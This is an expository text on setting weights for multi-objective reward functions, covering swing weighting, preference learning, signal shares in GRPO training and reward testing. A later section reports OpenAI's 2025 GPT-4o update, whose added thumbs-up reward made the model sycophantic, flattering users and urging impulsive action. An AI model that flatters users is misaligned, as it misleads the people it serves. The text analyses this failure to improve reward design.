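A swing score is valid only for the range it was based on. If the full-speed policy F is added to the list, deliveries run from 8 to 22 and energy from 15 down to 1 kWh. A kWh is still worth 1.2 deliveries to the designer. Each swing now covers 14 units, so the energy swing is worth 1.2 times as much as the delivery swing, and the scores should be 120 for energy and 100 for deliveries.

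If the designer repeats the old answer of 40, w falls to 0.4. The robot still follows A, because F wins only when w is below 0.2. But a policy that made 21 deliveries on 7 kWh would now score higher than A, although at the designer's real rate it is worse by the equivalent of 1.4 deliveries an hour.

People often make this mistake. Baron notes that Keeney, whose 2002 article describes 12 common errors in setting trade-offs, had called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake" in 1992. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found in 1978 that people make it even when explicitly told to take the ranges into account. They gave students this instruction and had them use SMART to evaluate apartments and sites for a liquefied gas plant. They then changed one range, such as the number of break-ins per year, and asked for new weights. The 20 students who had followed the instructions failed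 to adjust their weights properly. In a second experiment with only two features of a car, most people said no when the researchers doubled one range and asked directly whether the weights should change.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. In one task, which Baron describes, people weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days, from either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should have doubled the weight of vacation relative to salary. Monat reports that on the adjustment index mentioned earlier, where 1 means full adjustment, direct importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people take account of ranges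 to the extent that a task makes them compare values across objectives, which trade-off questions do much more than importance ratings.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods tested. The adjustment was worse when people stated ratios directly than when a regression inferred the weights. Monat puts the scores in that study between 0.17 and 0.75.

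Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested a more charitable reading of these results. On their account, people rate importance with a plausible range in mind, perhaps from a cheap flat to an expensive one, and see no reason to change their ratings because one flat has dropped off the list. The ratings would then be sound, and the analyst would only need to find out which range they refer to. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested something close to this and found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than the others. Monat objects that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people where their own scales began and ended.

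In one experiment, Monat therefore asked 42 students and staff at a US university to name a car price they would call terrible and one they would call excellent, do the same for fuel economy, and then rate the importance of each. They also gave swing weights for the same three cars, whose prices ran only from $22,900 to $23,100. The two methods agreed almost completely on the best car. But six people ranked the cheapest car above the middle one when using swing weights, which Monat counts as an error, and nobody did so when using importance ratings. Two thirds preferred the importance ratings, typically because they found them more intuitive or less confusing.

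This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cheapest car cost $100 less than the middle one and was worse by only one mile per gallon and one point for style, so somebody could sensibly prefer it. Monat also designed the experiments around the hardest case for swing weighting, a heavily weighted objective that barely varies. The experiments do support the idea that importance ratings can work if the same person also sets the ends of the scales. For the robot, that means asking what level of energy use would be terrible and what level would be excellent before asking how much energy matters.

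### Methods that disagree

If people had settled exchange rates in their heads, every careful method would find the same ones. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weigh the objectives for siting a nuclear waste repository in the United States. The participants used four methods: direct ratios of importance, swing weights, trade-off questions and pricing out. Each method came out differently depending on the test:

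| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do a person's answers within one method agree with each other? | Trade-off questions did worst |
| Do the methods agree with one another? | Pricing out was the outlier |
| Do the weights match those of managers at the Department of Energy? | Pricing out did best |

Borcherding and colleagues recommend combining trade-off questions with pricing out, and having an analyst help people sort out their inconsistencies. They doubt the usefulness of ratios and swing weights, which were consistent but did not match the managers' weights. That seems a little harsh. The managers knew more about the problem than the participants did, but their weights also came from answering an analyst's questions, so matching them doesn't show that a method's weights are right.

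Pöyhönen and Raimo Hämäläinen compared five methods in an experiment over the internet, and these also gave different weights. They attribute this to people often giving numbers that reflect only a ranking. Someone who feels that energy matters less than deliveries picks a number for energy that expresses "less" from those the method suggests. On a scale that starts at 100, it might well be 50. For the robot, 50 gives w = 1.5, where A and B tie, so a preference for round numbers could determine which policy is chosen.

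The same habit helps explain the splitting bias, in which an objective gets more weight when the analyst divides it into parts. Suppose the form lists energy for driving and energy for heating the parcels as separate items. The designer may give them 40 and 25, a total of 65, for the same 4 kWh that scored 40 before. Reward functions are prone to this because engineers tend to add terms one at a time. Knox and colleagues warn of a related problem, counting the same outcome twice. A driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts a dented bumper twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because repair costs already cover it.

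Trade-off questions also introduce a bias. With three or more objectives, the analyst needs a reference objective to compare the others with, usually the most or the least important. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, predicted that using the most important objective would raise the weights at both ends of the ranking and lower those in between, and that using the least important would do the reverse. In an experiment on choosing an apartment, 336 people answered several versions of the questions, and the choice of reference had a significant effect on the weights. Asking both sets of questions and combining the answers reduced the bias.

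No single method is reliable, so analysts look for contradictions between answers and ask the person who gave them to resolve them. Suppose the robot's designer says that a kWh is worth 1.2 deliveries and a noise complaint is worth 12 deliveries. A complaint should then be worth 10 kWh, so if the designer says 4 kWh when asked directly, at least one of the three answers has to change. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose textbook shaped the field, thought people seldom have trouble resolving such contradictions because they usually feel surer of some answers than of others. Baron and colleagues found support for this in a study of health outcomes. People did not seriously object to making their answers consistent, and different methods were more likely to agree afterwards. In another study, Baron and Joshua Greene reduced insensitivity to quantity by letting people choose both amounts in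 the trade. The designer would name any energy saving and any number of deliveries that seem equally valuable, without a range from the analyst.

Often several people with a stake in the result, rather than the designer, have to agree on the weights. Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure for groups. Everyone spreads 100 points over the objectives, considering each objective's range, and those whose answers differ most explain their reasons. The group votes again until it agrees on how to rank the objectives. Then everyone assigns points that fit that ranking, and the group discusses the averages until it accepts them. If some disagreement remains, the analyst checks whether it affects the choice, and often it doesn't. In the robot's case, suppose a dispatcher gives energy 15 of the 100 points and an energy manager gives it 32. Their answers imply a w of about 0.5 and 1.4, respectively,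 but both lead to A.

Parnell and Trainor also report that their students say they understand swing weights but then go back to rating plain importance for any measure they think they know well. They propose a grid that separates how much a measure matters to the decision from how much it varies, which makes everyone consider both and records their reasons. The US Army used the grid to compare about 100 installations before the base closures of 2005. Three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define its rows and columns.

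### Kilometres per crash

For a finished reward function, the calculation can run the other way: take the weights as given, work out the trade they imply and ask whether anyone would accept it. Knox and colleagues do this with indifference points. They choose three outcomes. One is a safe default that is always available, such as staying parked. The others are a risk that pays off, such as a completed trip, and the same risk going wrong, such as a crash halfway. If their total rewards are G_safe, G_win and G_lose, the gamble scores the same as the safe default when

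G_safe = p × G_win + (1 − p) × G_lose,

where p is the probability of success. Solving for it gives

p = (G_safe − G_lose) / (G_win − G_lose).

Few people have an opinion about p, so Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. There are p/(1 − p) completed trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ended in it:

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

With the invented scores used earlier, p is 0.9 and the formula gives the same 95 km per crash.

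Knox and colleagues compared the result with estimates of how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the worst record and those in their fifties the best. The paper also estimates a figure for drunk teenagers by assuming 37 times the risk of sober ones. Since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, the risk that American society accepts presumably lies between the two teenage figures. All nine reward functions allow far more risk than that. Real-world standards hardly apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but they do apply to the others.

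A designer can also use this check to choose the penalty. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre, earns 0 while parked and loses P for each crash. A policy that crashes once every D kilometres earns D − P between crashes, so driving is better than staying parked only if D is greater than P. A designer who would not put a car on the road unless it could drive a million kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of at least a million.

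The same can be done for the delivery robot, which earns 14 points an hour under policy A at w = 1.2. A penalty of 500 for knocking somebody over cancels about 36 hours of work (500/14), so the reward favours working over standing idle even if the robot hits someone every 37 hours. This is true although the penalty is 500 times the reward for a delivery. Setting the limit at one collision in 10,000 hours would require a penalty of 140,000. Most people would find it easier to defend a limit stated in hours than a penalty stated in points.

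### Learning the weights from choices

People who can't put a number on a trade-off can often say which of two behaviours they prefer. Each choice limits the weights that could explain it. For example, if someone chooses the robot behaviour that uses less energy, that rules out any weights that would score the other behaviour higher.

| Choice | Implied w |
|---|---|
| B over A | above 1.5 |
| C over A | above 2.83 |
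| D over A | above 3 |
| D over C | above 3.5 |
| D over B | above 4.5 |
| C over B | above 5.5 |

The opposite choice puts w below the same value. Someone who prefers B to both A and D has a w between 1.5 and 4.5. That range is enough for the robot, so the person doesn't have to name an exchange rate.

Since people aren't perfectly consistent, algorithms treat each choice as evidence and not as proof. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of choosing B over A depends on the difference between their total rewards:

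P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of B − reward of A))).

Suppose an algorithm assigns equal probability to w = 1.2 and w = 3. At 1.2, A scores 0.6 higher than B, and the model gives a 35 per cent chance that the person chooses B. At 3, B scores 3 higher than A, and the chance is 95 per cent. If the person chooses B, the probability that w is 3 rises from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.35), or 73 per cent. A second choice of B would raise it to 88 per cent.

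In this model, the overall size of the weights represents how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher reward. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the exchange rate or the best policy, but the model then predicts that the person will almost never pick the option with the lower reward.

MORAL, the system by Peschl and colleagues that learns one reward function per expert, finds its weights in this way while it trains the agent. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and trains the agent on their average. Then it shows a person two recent runs, asks which is better, updates the distribution and trains again. It chooses the two runs so that either answer should rule out as many weights as possible. For the robot, if w could be anything from 0 to 6, comparing A and D would be a good start, because it splits the range in half at 3.

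Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had 75 steps to help six lost people and fight a fire. A program judged the runs, preferring whichever saved more people and using time at the fire extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this strict priority here because no run can spend more than 75 steps at the extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. After 1,000 comparisons, an agent trained with a standard method that learns a single reward saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The test was not quite even, since MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

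The other grid world had packages to deliver, people to help and tiles to clean. MORAL mostly matched the balance of the three that the judge wanted, across a wide range of preferences. Asking 50 randomly chosen questions gave worse results than asking 25 carefully chosen ones. Errors rose sharply when the judge answered at random 10 per cent of the time. Even with 30 per cent random answers, carefully chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

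Programs gave all the answers in these tests, and people make errors that random noise doesn't imitate. In an experiment by Baron, 53 people said how much they would pay to save travel time when buying a CD player or a television, or how far they would travel for a lower price. The televisions cost three times as much as the CD players, and the implied value of an hour was 1.8 to 2 times as high for the televisions, although the time saved was the same. People seem to judge a saving as a share of the price. More questions of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the errors are all in the same direction. Weights learned from the choices of people watching a robot on a quiet morning may therefore be wrong for the Christmas rush.

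A learning algorithm can also treat a preference that fits no weighted sum as a careless mistake. The owner whose charging point supplies only 2 kWh per hour prefers C to every other policy. By the table, preferring C to B means that w is above 5.5, while preferring C to D means that it is below 3.5. An analyst who heard both answers would ask the owner about the contradiction. The Bradley–Terry model treats it as chance and fits a weight anyway, but no weight will make the robot follow C.

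With enough recorded choices, an engineer can fit all the weights at once. Williams (2024) did this for language models in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on each of 12 principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness. Williams trained a separate scoring model for each principle, then used logistic regression on a set of human preferences to find the weights. Logistic regression uses the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model and finds the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

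Every principle got a positive weight except avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which got a negative one. People tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A regression can produce a negative weight just because two scores measure nearly the same thing, but this score was only weakly correlated with the others, so the weight probably reflects what people chose, though they might not endorse that preference on reflection. Because the weight is a separate number, an engineer can set it to zero or make it positive without collecting new comparisons. When Williams did this, the combined score predicted the recorded choices slightly less well, as one would expect if people chose some answers because they were flattering.

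Fitting the weights may not have helped much. Williams also tried other ways of combining the 12 scores, including taking the lowest, the median or the product. All of them beat a single scoring model trained on general principles, but the differences among them were indistinguishable from noise. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so Dawes's result may apply here too: when the scores mostly rise and fall together, almost any sensible combination ranks the answers similarly.

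## Checking how much each objective influences behaviour

Weights that correctly express a designer's trade-offs may still not show how much each objective will affect what the agent learns. An objective with a large weight may have no effect, and one with a small weight may determine almost all of the agent's behaviour.

| Quantity | Definition | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | The number that multiplies an objective's reward in the sum | Read it in the code |
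| Signal share | The fraction of the variance of the total reward that one weighted objective accounts for | Log each reward separately and calculate it |
| Influence | How much the learned behaviour changes when an objective's reward or weight changes | Make the change, train again and compare |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It matters because an agent learns from differences between rewards. If an objective gives the same reward whatever the agent does, its variance is zero and the agent can learn nothing from it, however large its weight.

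### A dean with three equal weights

*Ratings and rankings*, the study of composite indicators mentioned earlier, begins with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, so she scores each member of staff by the average of these three indicators. The paper then measures how much each indicator counts in practice by its squared correlation with the final score, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion.

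Suppose the three indicators are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The average then has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1, and its squared correlation with publications is 7/9, or 0.778. The paper mistakenly gives 0.016 for each of the other two. The correct figure is 1/9, or 0.111, because the squared correlations of unrelated indicators with their own average must add up to 1. Even with the correct figure, publications count seven times as much as teaching in a score that the dean meant to be balanced.

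Dividing each indicator by its standard deviation, as in the normalisation described earlier, solves that problem, but correlations between indicators can still make their influence unequal. Suppose all three indicators have a variance of 1 and equal weights, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the score is 1/4.4 = 0.227 for publications, and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 for teaching and for administration. Publications count about a third as much as teaching, because the score counts twice whatever teaching and administration have in common. The dean could make all three count equally with weights of 46 per cent for publications and 27 per cent for each of the others.

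A squared correlation captures only straight-line relationships. *Ratings and rankings* therefore proposes a more general measure, the main effect, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905 under another name:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

Here y is the final score, xᵢ is one indicator, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average score among cases with the same value of that indicator. If those averages differ widely, the indicator accounts for much of the variation in the score. The main effect is the fraction of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. It equals the squared correlation when the relationship is a straight line, but when the relationship is U-shaped, the correlation can be near zero even though the main effect is large.

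Saltelli and colleagues applied the measure to the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking. The main effects of correlated indicators can add up to more than 1 (here they came to 2.22), so the last column shows them rescaled to percentages.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Rescaled main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 17% |
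| Staff–student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 24% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |

Recruiters' opinions had more than twice the importance their weight suggested, and the staff–student ratio, the ranking's main indicator of teaching, had less than half. The mismatch was more extreme in the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009, where the four weights ran from 11 to 33 per cent but all four main effects lay between 0.78 and 0.84. School enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but a slightly higher main effect. The four indicators were so strongly correlated that each ranked the countries in much the same order, and *Ratings and rankings* calls the weights "little more than cosmetic".

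### When no weights give the stated importance

The publisher of a ranking might respond by adjusting the weights until the main effects match the stated importance. *Ratings and rankings* works out which weights would do this, assuming straight-line relationships. There is always exactly one solution (apart from the overall scale),

w = c × Σ⁻¹g,

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances, g lists the desired correlation of each indicator with the score multiplied by that indicator's standard deviation, and c makes the weights add up to 1. But some of the weights in that solution may be negative, and then no set of ordinary weights will do.

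Suppose the dean wants administration to be a quarter as important as teaching. Even if she lowers its weight to zero, it's still about half as important (0.7² = 0.49), because people who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration too. To get down to a quarter, she would have to give administration a weight of about −0.31 for every unit of weight on teaching, which would penalise staff for doing administrative work well.

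By this calculation, four of the five published indices in the paper would have needed at least one negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which gives a weight of 2/7 each to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". Their main effects were 0.64 and 0.06, mostly because some parts of the index are negatively correlated and partly cancel out. Making the two equally important would require weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

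This mismatch is an error only if someone meant the weights to measure importance, as publishers of rankings usually do. If the dean had chosen her weights as exchange rates, based on how many hours of teaching one more paper is worth to the university, then changing them to equalise the main effects would make them wrong. The same is true of rewards. An objective's share is useful for seeing where the differences in reward come from, but it isn't a target in itself.

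### The signal share of a reward

People who train language models often add up rewards for correctness, format, length and so on. In a common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It learns only from differences within the group, so the group is the natural place to measure signal shares:

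shareᵢ = Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) / Var(R).

R is the total reward, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Psychometricians introduced this share in 1968 as the "effective weight". The shares always add up to 1. When the objectives are uncorrelated, each share equals the squared correlation from the dean's first example. In her second example, the shares are 22.7 per cent for publications and 38.6 per cent for each of the other two objectives.

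Take a group of four answers, with a weight of 1 on each reward:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Correctness has a variance of 9, format has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is zero, so the total has a variance of 9.25. Correctness accounts for 97.3 per cent of that variance and format for 2.7 per cent, although their nominal weights are equal.

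Raising the weight on format to 6 would give each of the two objectives a share of 50 per cent. The totals would become 3, 3, 9 and −3, so a wrong answer in the right format would score the same as a right answer in the wrong format. Hardly anyone would want that, and a share of 2.7 per cent may be appropriate for format. The engineer can still take the low share as a warning that the model may be slow to learn the format from this signal.

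GRPO also divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the totals. This scales all the objectives in a group equally, so it doesn't change their shares, but the objective with the largest scale mostly determines the divisor. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, one of which varies on a much larger scale than the others. Its own variance makes up 91.1 per cent of the variance of the total, and adding its covariances with the other two brings its share to 93.3 per cent. The other two have a correlation of 0.98 and together account for the remaining 6.7 per cent. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes that such a reward can dominate training even when the others have non-negligible weights.

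Shares also change from one group to the next. If all four answers are correct, correctness has no variance and format has a share of 100 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on format, so the two well-formatted answers end up one standard deviation above the average and the other two one below, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. A reward that hardly matters on hard questions can therefore control what the model learns from easy ones, and more questions become easy as training goes on. *SAW* (2026) shows this in an experiment that taught a model to use software tools, with equal weights on the rewards. The correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing. A share measured in the first few steps may therefore be a poor guide to the share thousands of steps later.

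Correlation affects rewards just as it affected the dean's indicators. In another experiment on tool use, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, normalised each reward by its standard deviation and gave accuracy a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5. If the two were uncorrelated, their shares of the weighted sum's variance would be 80 and 20 per cent. The paper's figures imply an average correlation of about 0.65, which makes the shares roughly 70 and 30 per cent. The correlation came largely from the reward's design, which set every secondary reward to zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero. Correlations between rewards accounted for 34 per cent of the sum's variance with two rewards, 49 per cent with three and 57 per cent with four.

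Olaleye and colleagues tried correcting for this by removing the correlations before adding the rewards, and ran into the dean's problem of negative weights. With two positively weighted rewards, the correction turns the smaller weight negative as soon as their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²),

where a and b are the nominal weights. For weights of 1 and 0.3 the limit is 0.55. On a set of maths problems the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training, so the algorithm favoured answers that were correct but badly formatted. Over 500 steps the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Olaleye and colleagues are clear that the correction suits only one reading of the weights. If the weights are exchange rates between the original rewards, correlation calls for no correction.

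### Behaviour that changes in jumps

Signal shares measure how much each objective contributes to the reward, which can differ considerably from how much it influences the behaviour an agent learns. The next table lists energy's share of the variance in the delivery robot's reward alongside the policy that earns the most reward. The shares are calculated from a log in which policies A to D appear equally often, and deliveries account for the rest of the variance.

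| w | Signal share of energy | Best policy | Deliveries per hour | Energy, kWh per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | A | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | −42% | A | 20 | 5 |
| 1.4 | −68% | A | 20 | 5 |
| 1.6 | −83% | B | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | −18% | B | 17 | 3 |
| 4.4 | 234% | B | 17 | 3 |
| 4.6 | 229% | D | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 142% | D | 8 | 1 |

At w = 1, policies that use more energy tend to earn more in total, because their extra deliveries outweigh the energy penalty. The penalty and the total therefore move in opposite directions, which produces the negative shares. *Ratings and rankings* objects to this measure because a quantity that can be negative isn't a true portion of the variance. The main effect is never negative, but it hides the conflict between the objectives, which a reward designer will usually want to know about.

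Raising the weight w from 1.6 to 4.4 increases the share of energy from −83 to 234 per cent but doesn't change how the robot behaves. A much smaller increase, from 1.4 to 1.6, cuts energy use by 40 per cent. You can't predict from the weight or the share where the behaviour will change.

The jumps occur at the switch points from the first section, where two policies earn the same total reward. At w = 1.5, A and B both earn 12.5. As w passes 1.5, deliveries and energy use change abruptly but the best achievable reward does not, so an engineer who monitors only the total reward would miss the switch.

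Most real agents can choose among far more than four policies, so the steps are often small enough to look like a curve, and imperfect training blurs them further. One rule holds for any set of policies: raising the weight on an objective, with the other weights fixed, never makes the best policy worse on that objective. To see why, suppose the best policy at w makes D deliveries with E kWh, and the best policy at a higher weight w′ makes D′ deliveries with E′ kWh. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

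D − wE ≥ D′ − wE′ and D′ − w′E′ ≥ D − w′E.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the deliveries leaves (w′ − w)(E − E′) ≥ 0, so E′ can't be larger than E. If energy use rises in an experiment when its weight is increased, either the agent has failed to find the best policy or the difference is noise.

One of these jumps led to a particularly unhelpful policy in an early experiment with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, used a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to escape from a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. The three objectives were to minimise time steps, backward acceleration and forward acceleration. Nguyen tried six sets of weights. Three of them gave time zero weight, and with each of those the agent learned never to accelerate. This policy was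 correct for those weights, because a car that sits still incurs no acceleration penalty.

Nguyen describes the weight on time as too low, but tested no weights between 0 and 0.5, so the experiment can't show the weight below which the car stays in the valley. That threshold may well be above 0. Suppose, with invented figures and no discounting of later rewards, that the car can escape in 60 steps if it accelerates at every step, and that an episode otherwise ends after 100 steps. Escaping then saves 40 time penalties and incurs 60 acceleration penalties. If each kind of acceleration has a weight of 0.5, the acceleration penalties total 30, and the car stays in the valley for any weight on time below 0.75.

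In a larger system, behaviour can change gradually as a weight changes. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to decide which notifications LinkedIn should send to its users. Its reward was a weighted sum of visits to the site, clicks on notifications and a penalty for each notification sent. They tried four weights on predicted visits, kept the other two weights fixed and trained the agent ten times at each setting, because results varied from run to run. As the weight on visits rose, the agent sent more notifications, gained more predicted visits and incurred a larger total penalty for the notifications it sent.

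They ran this test on logged data, without exposing any users to the new policies. This takes far fewer resources and is much safer than a live experiment, but it is less accurate. In a separate comparison of six policies, estimates from the log were systematically too high but mostly ranked the policies similarly to live tests. The published charts omit the values to protect confidential information, so outsiders can see the direction of the effect but not its size.

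A sweep can also show that a weight has little effect. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes normalising each reward separately, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximises that objective regardless of the weights.

### The reward that OpenAI added to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version four days after the rollout started. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

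*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), a longer account published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift worse. This fits the regression described in the previous section, in which people tended to prefer the more sycophantic of two answers.

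OpenAI did not publish its weights or signal shares, but a simple example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose training uses a single reward, which has a share of 100 per cent. Adding a second, unrelated reward with the same variance reduces the first reward's share to 50 per cent, even though its weight hasn't changed. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the total, a given difference in the first reward has only 71 per cent of its former effect on an answer's score.

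OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Jumps in behaviour could explain how changes that are harmless separately cause harm together. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the primary reward might give an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one. A new reward favours the flattering answer by 0.6, and another change favours it by a further 0.6. The honest answer still scores 0.4 higher with either change alone, but the flattering one scores 0.2 higher with both, so testing the changes separately would not have revealed the problem.

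OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. The user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the user tests were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

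All of this comes from OpenAI, which described its explanation as an early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison between the full update and the same update without the feedback reward, which would have measured that reward's influence directly. Without that comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

### How to test a reward

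The following tests start with the cheapest.

1. Log each reward separately for a few dozen steps and calculate the signal shares and the correlations. Do this within groups if the algorithm compares answers within groups, and repeat it as training progresses. A share of exactly zero often means a bug. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' early runs on maths problems, the format reward checked for JSON, a format meant for data, so it was zero for every answer.

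2. Change one weight at a time and train again. Halving it, doubling it and multiplying it by four is a reasonable start. Train several times at each setting, since otherwise a lucky run can pass for an effect of the weight. Where two neighbouring settings give very different behaviour, try some values in between to find the jump.

3. Remove each objective in turn and train again with the rest. For a change that bundles several new rewards, as OpenAI's did, also compare the complete bundle with versions that leave out one reward each.

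4. For every run, report the return on each objective in its own units, along with anything important that the reward leaves out. The weighted total isn't enough. With four rewards, Olaleye and colleagues' method achieved a 3.9 per cent higher weighted reward in training than GDPO, but its accuracy on new tasks was about 3 percentage points lower in the two runs that they checked.

Here is what the designer who arrived at w = 1.2 by swing weighting would find for the robot:

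| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal share of energy at w = 1.2 | −54% |
| Weight halved to 0.6 | A: 20 deliveries, 5 kWh |
| Weight unchanged at 1.2 | A: 20 deliveries, 5 kWh |
| Weight doubled to 2.4 | B: 17 deliveries, 3 kWh |
| Weight multiplied by four, to 4.8 | D: 8 deliveries, 1 kWh |
| Energy removed | A: 20 deliveries, 5 kWh |
| Deliveries removed | D: 8 deliveries, 1 kWh |

Removing the energy penalty doesn't change which of these four policies is chosen, so the penalty has no influence on that choice at its current weight. The weight may still be right, because A is the right policy if a kWh really is worth 1.2 deliveries. In the sweep, the penalty starts to affect the choice at a weight between 1.2 and 2.4, and a few more runs would show that the change happens at 1.5.

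An objective that has no influence among the policies an agent has found so far can still rule out a much worse one that it finds later, so the penalty may not be safe to delete. If the robot later discovers the full-speed policy F, which makes 22 deliveries on 15 kWh, an agent without the penalty will switch to it and triple its energy use. With the penalty, F earns 4 points an hour and A earns 14.

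Removing a reward can also mislead when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. If the robot's reward penalised both energy use and battery drain, removing either penalty might change nothing because the other would still discourage the same behaviour. The correlations from the first test show which rewards to remove together. Olaleye and colleagues suggest merging such rewards before training.

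Sweeping several weights takes a lot of compute. Prabhakar and colleagues trained their agent 40 times to study a single weight. Doing the same for each of five weights would take 200 runs and would still miss effects that appear only when two weights change at once.

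## Balancing objectives during training

Some algorithms rescale the objectives while the agent learns, instead of retraining it with many different weights. The designer states a preference once, such as "both matter equally" or "deliveries matter more", and the algorithm is designed to give each objective the corresponding influence, whatever the units of its reward.

### A separate limit for each objective

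Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, developed an early method of this kind for robots, MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation). A policy gives every possible action a probability. With a weighted sum, the algorithm combines the rewards and then adjusts these probabilities. MO-MPO adjusts them separately for each objective and then combines the results:

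1. For each objective k, estimate Qₖ(s, a), the return on that objective if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its current policy afterwards.
2. For each objective, find the action probabilities qₖ that raise the average Qₖ as far as possible without moving further than a distance εₖ from the current policy.
3. Train one new policy to imitate all the qₖ at once, with another limit on how far it may move in a single update.

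The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/π(a)),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The designer expresses a preference through the limits. An objective with a larger ε can pull the policy further at each update, and an objective with an ε of zero has no influence. These are limits on how the policy changes, so they don't cap any outcome, such as the robot's electricity use.

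The solution to step 2 is

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ),

where π is the current policy and ηₖ is a number known as the temperature. A high temperature leaves the probabilities almost as they were, and a low one concentrates them on the best actions. The algorithm finds the temperature that uses up the allowed distance by minimising

ηεₖ + η × E_s[log E_a[exp(Qₖ(s, a)/η)]],

where E_s is an average over situations and E_a an average over the current policy's actions.

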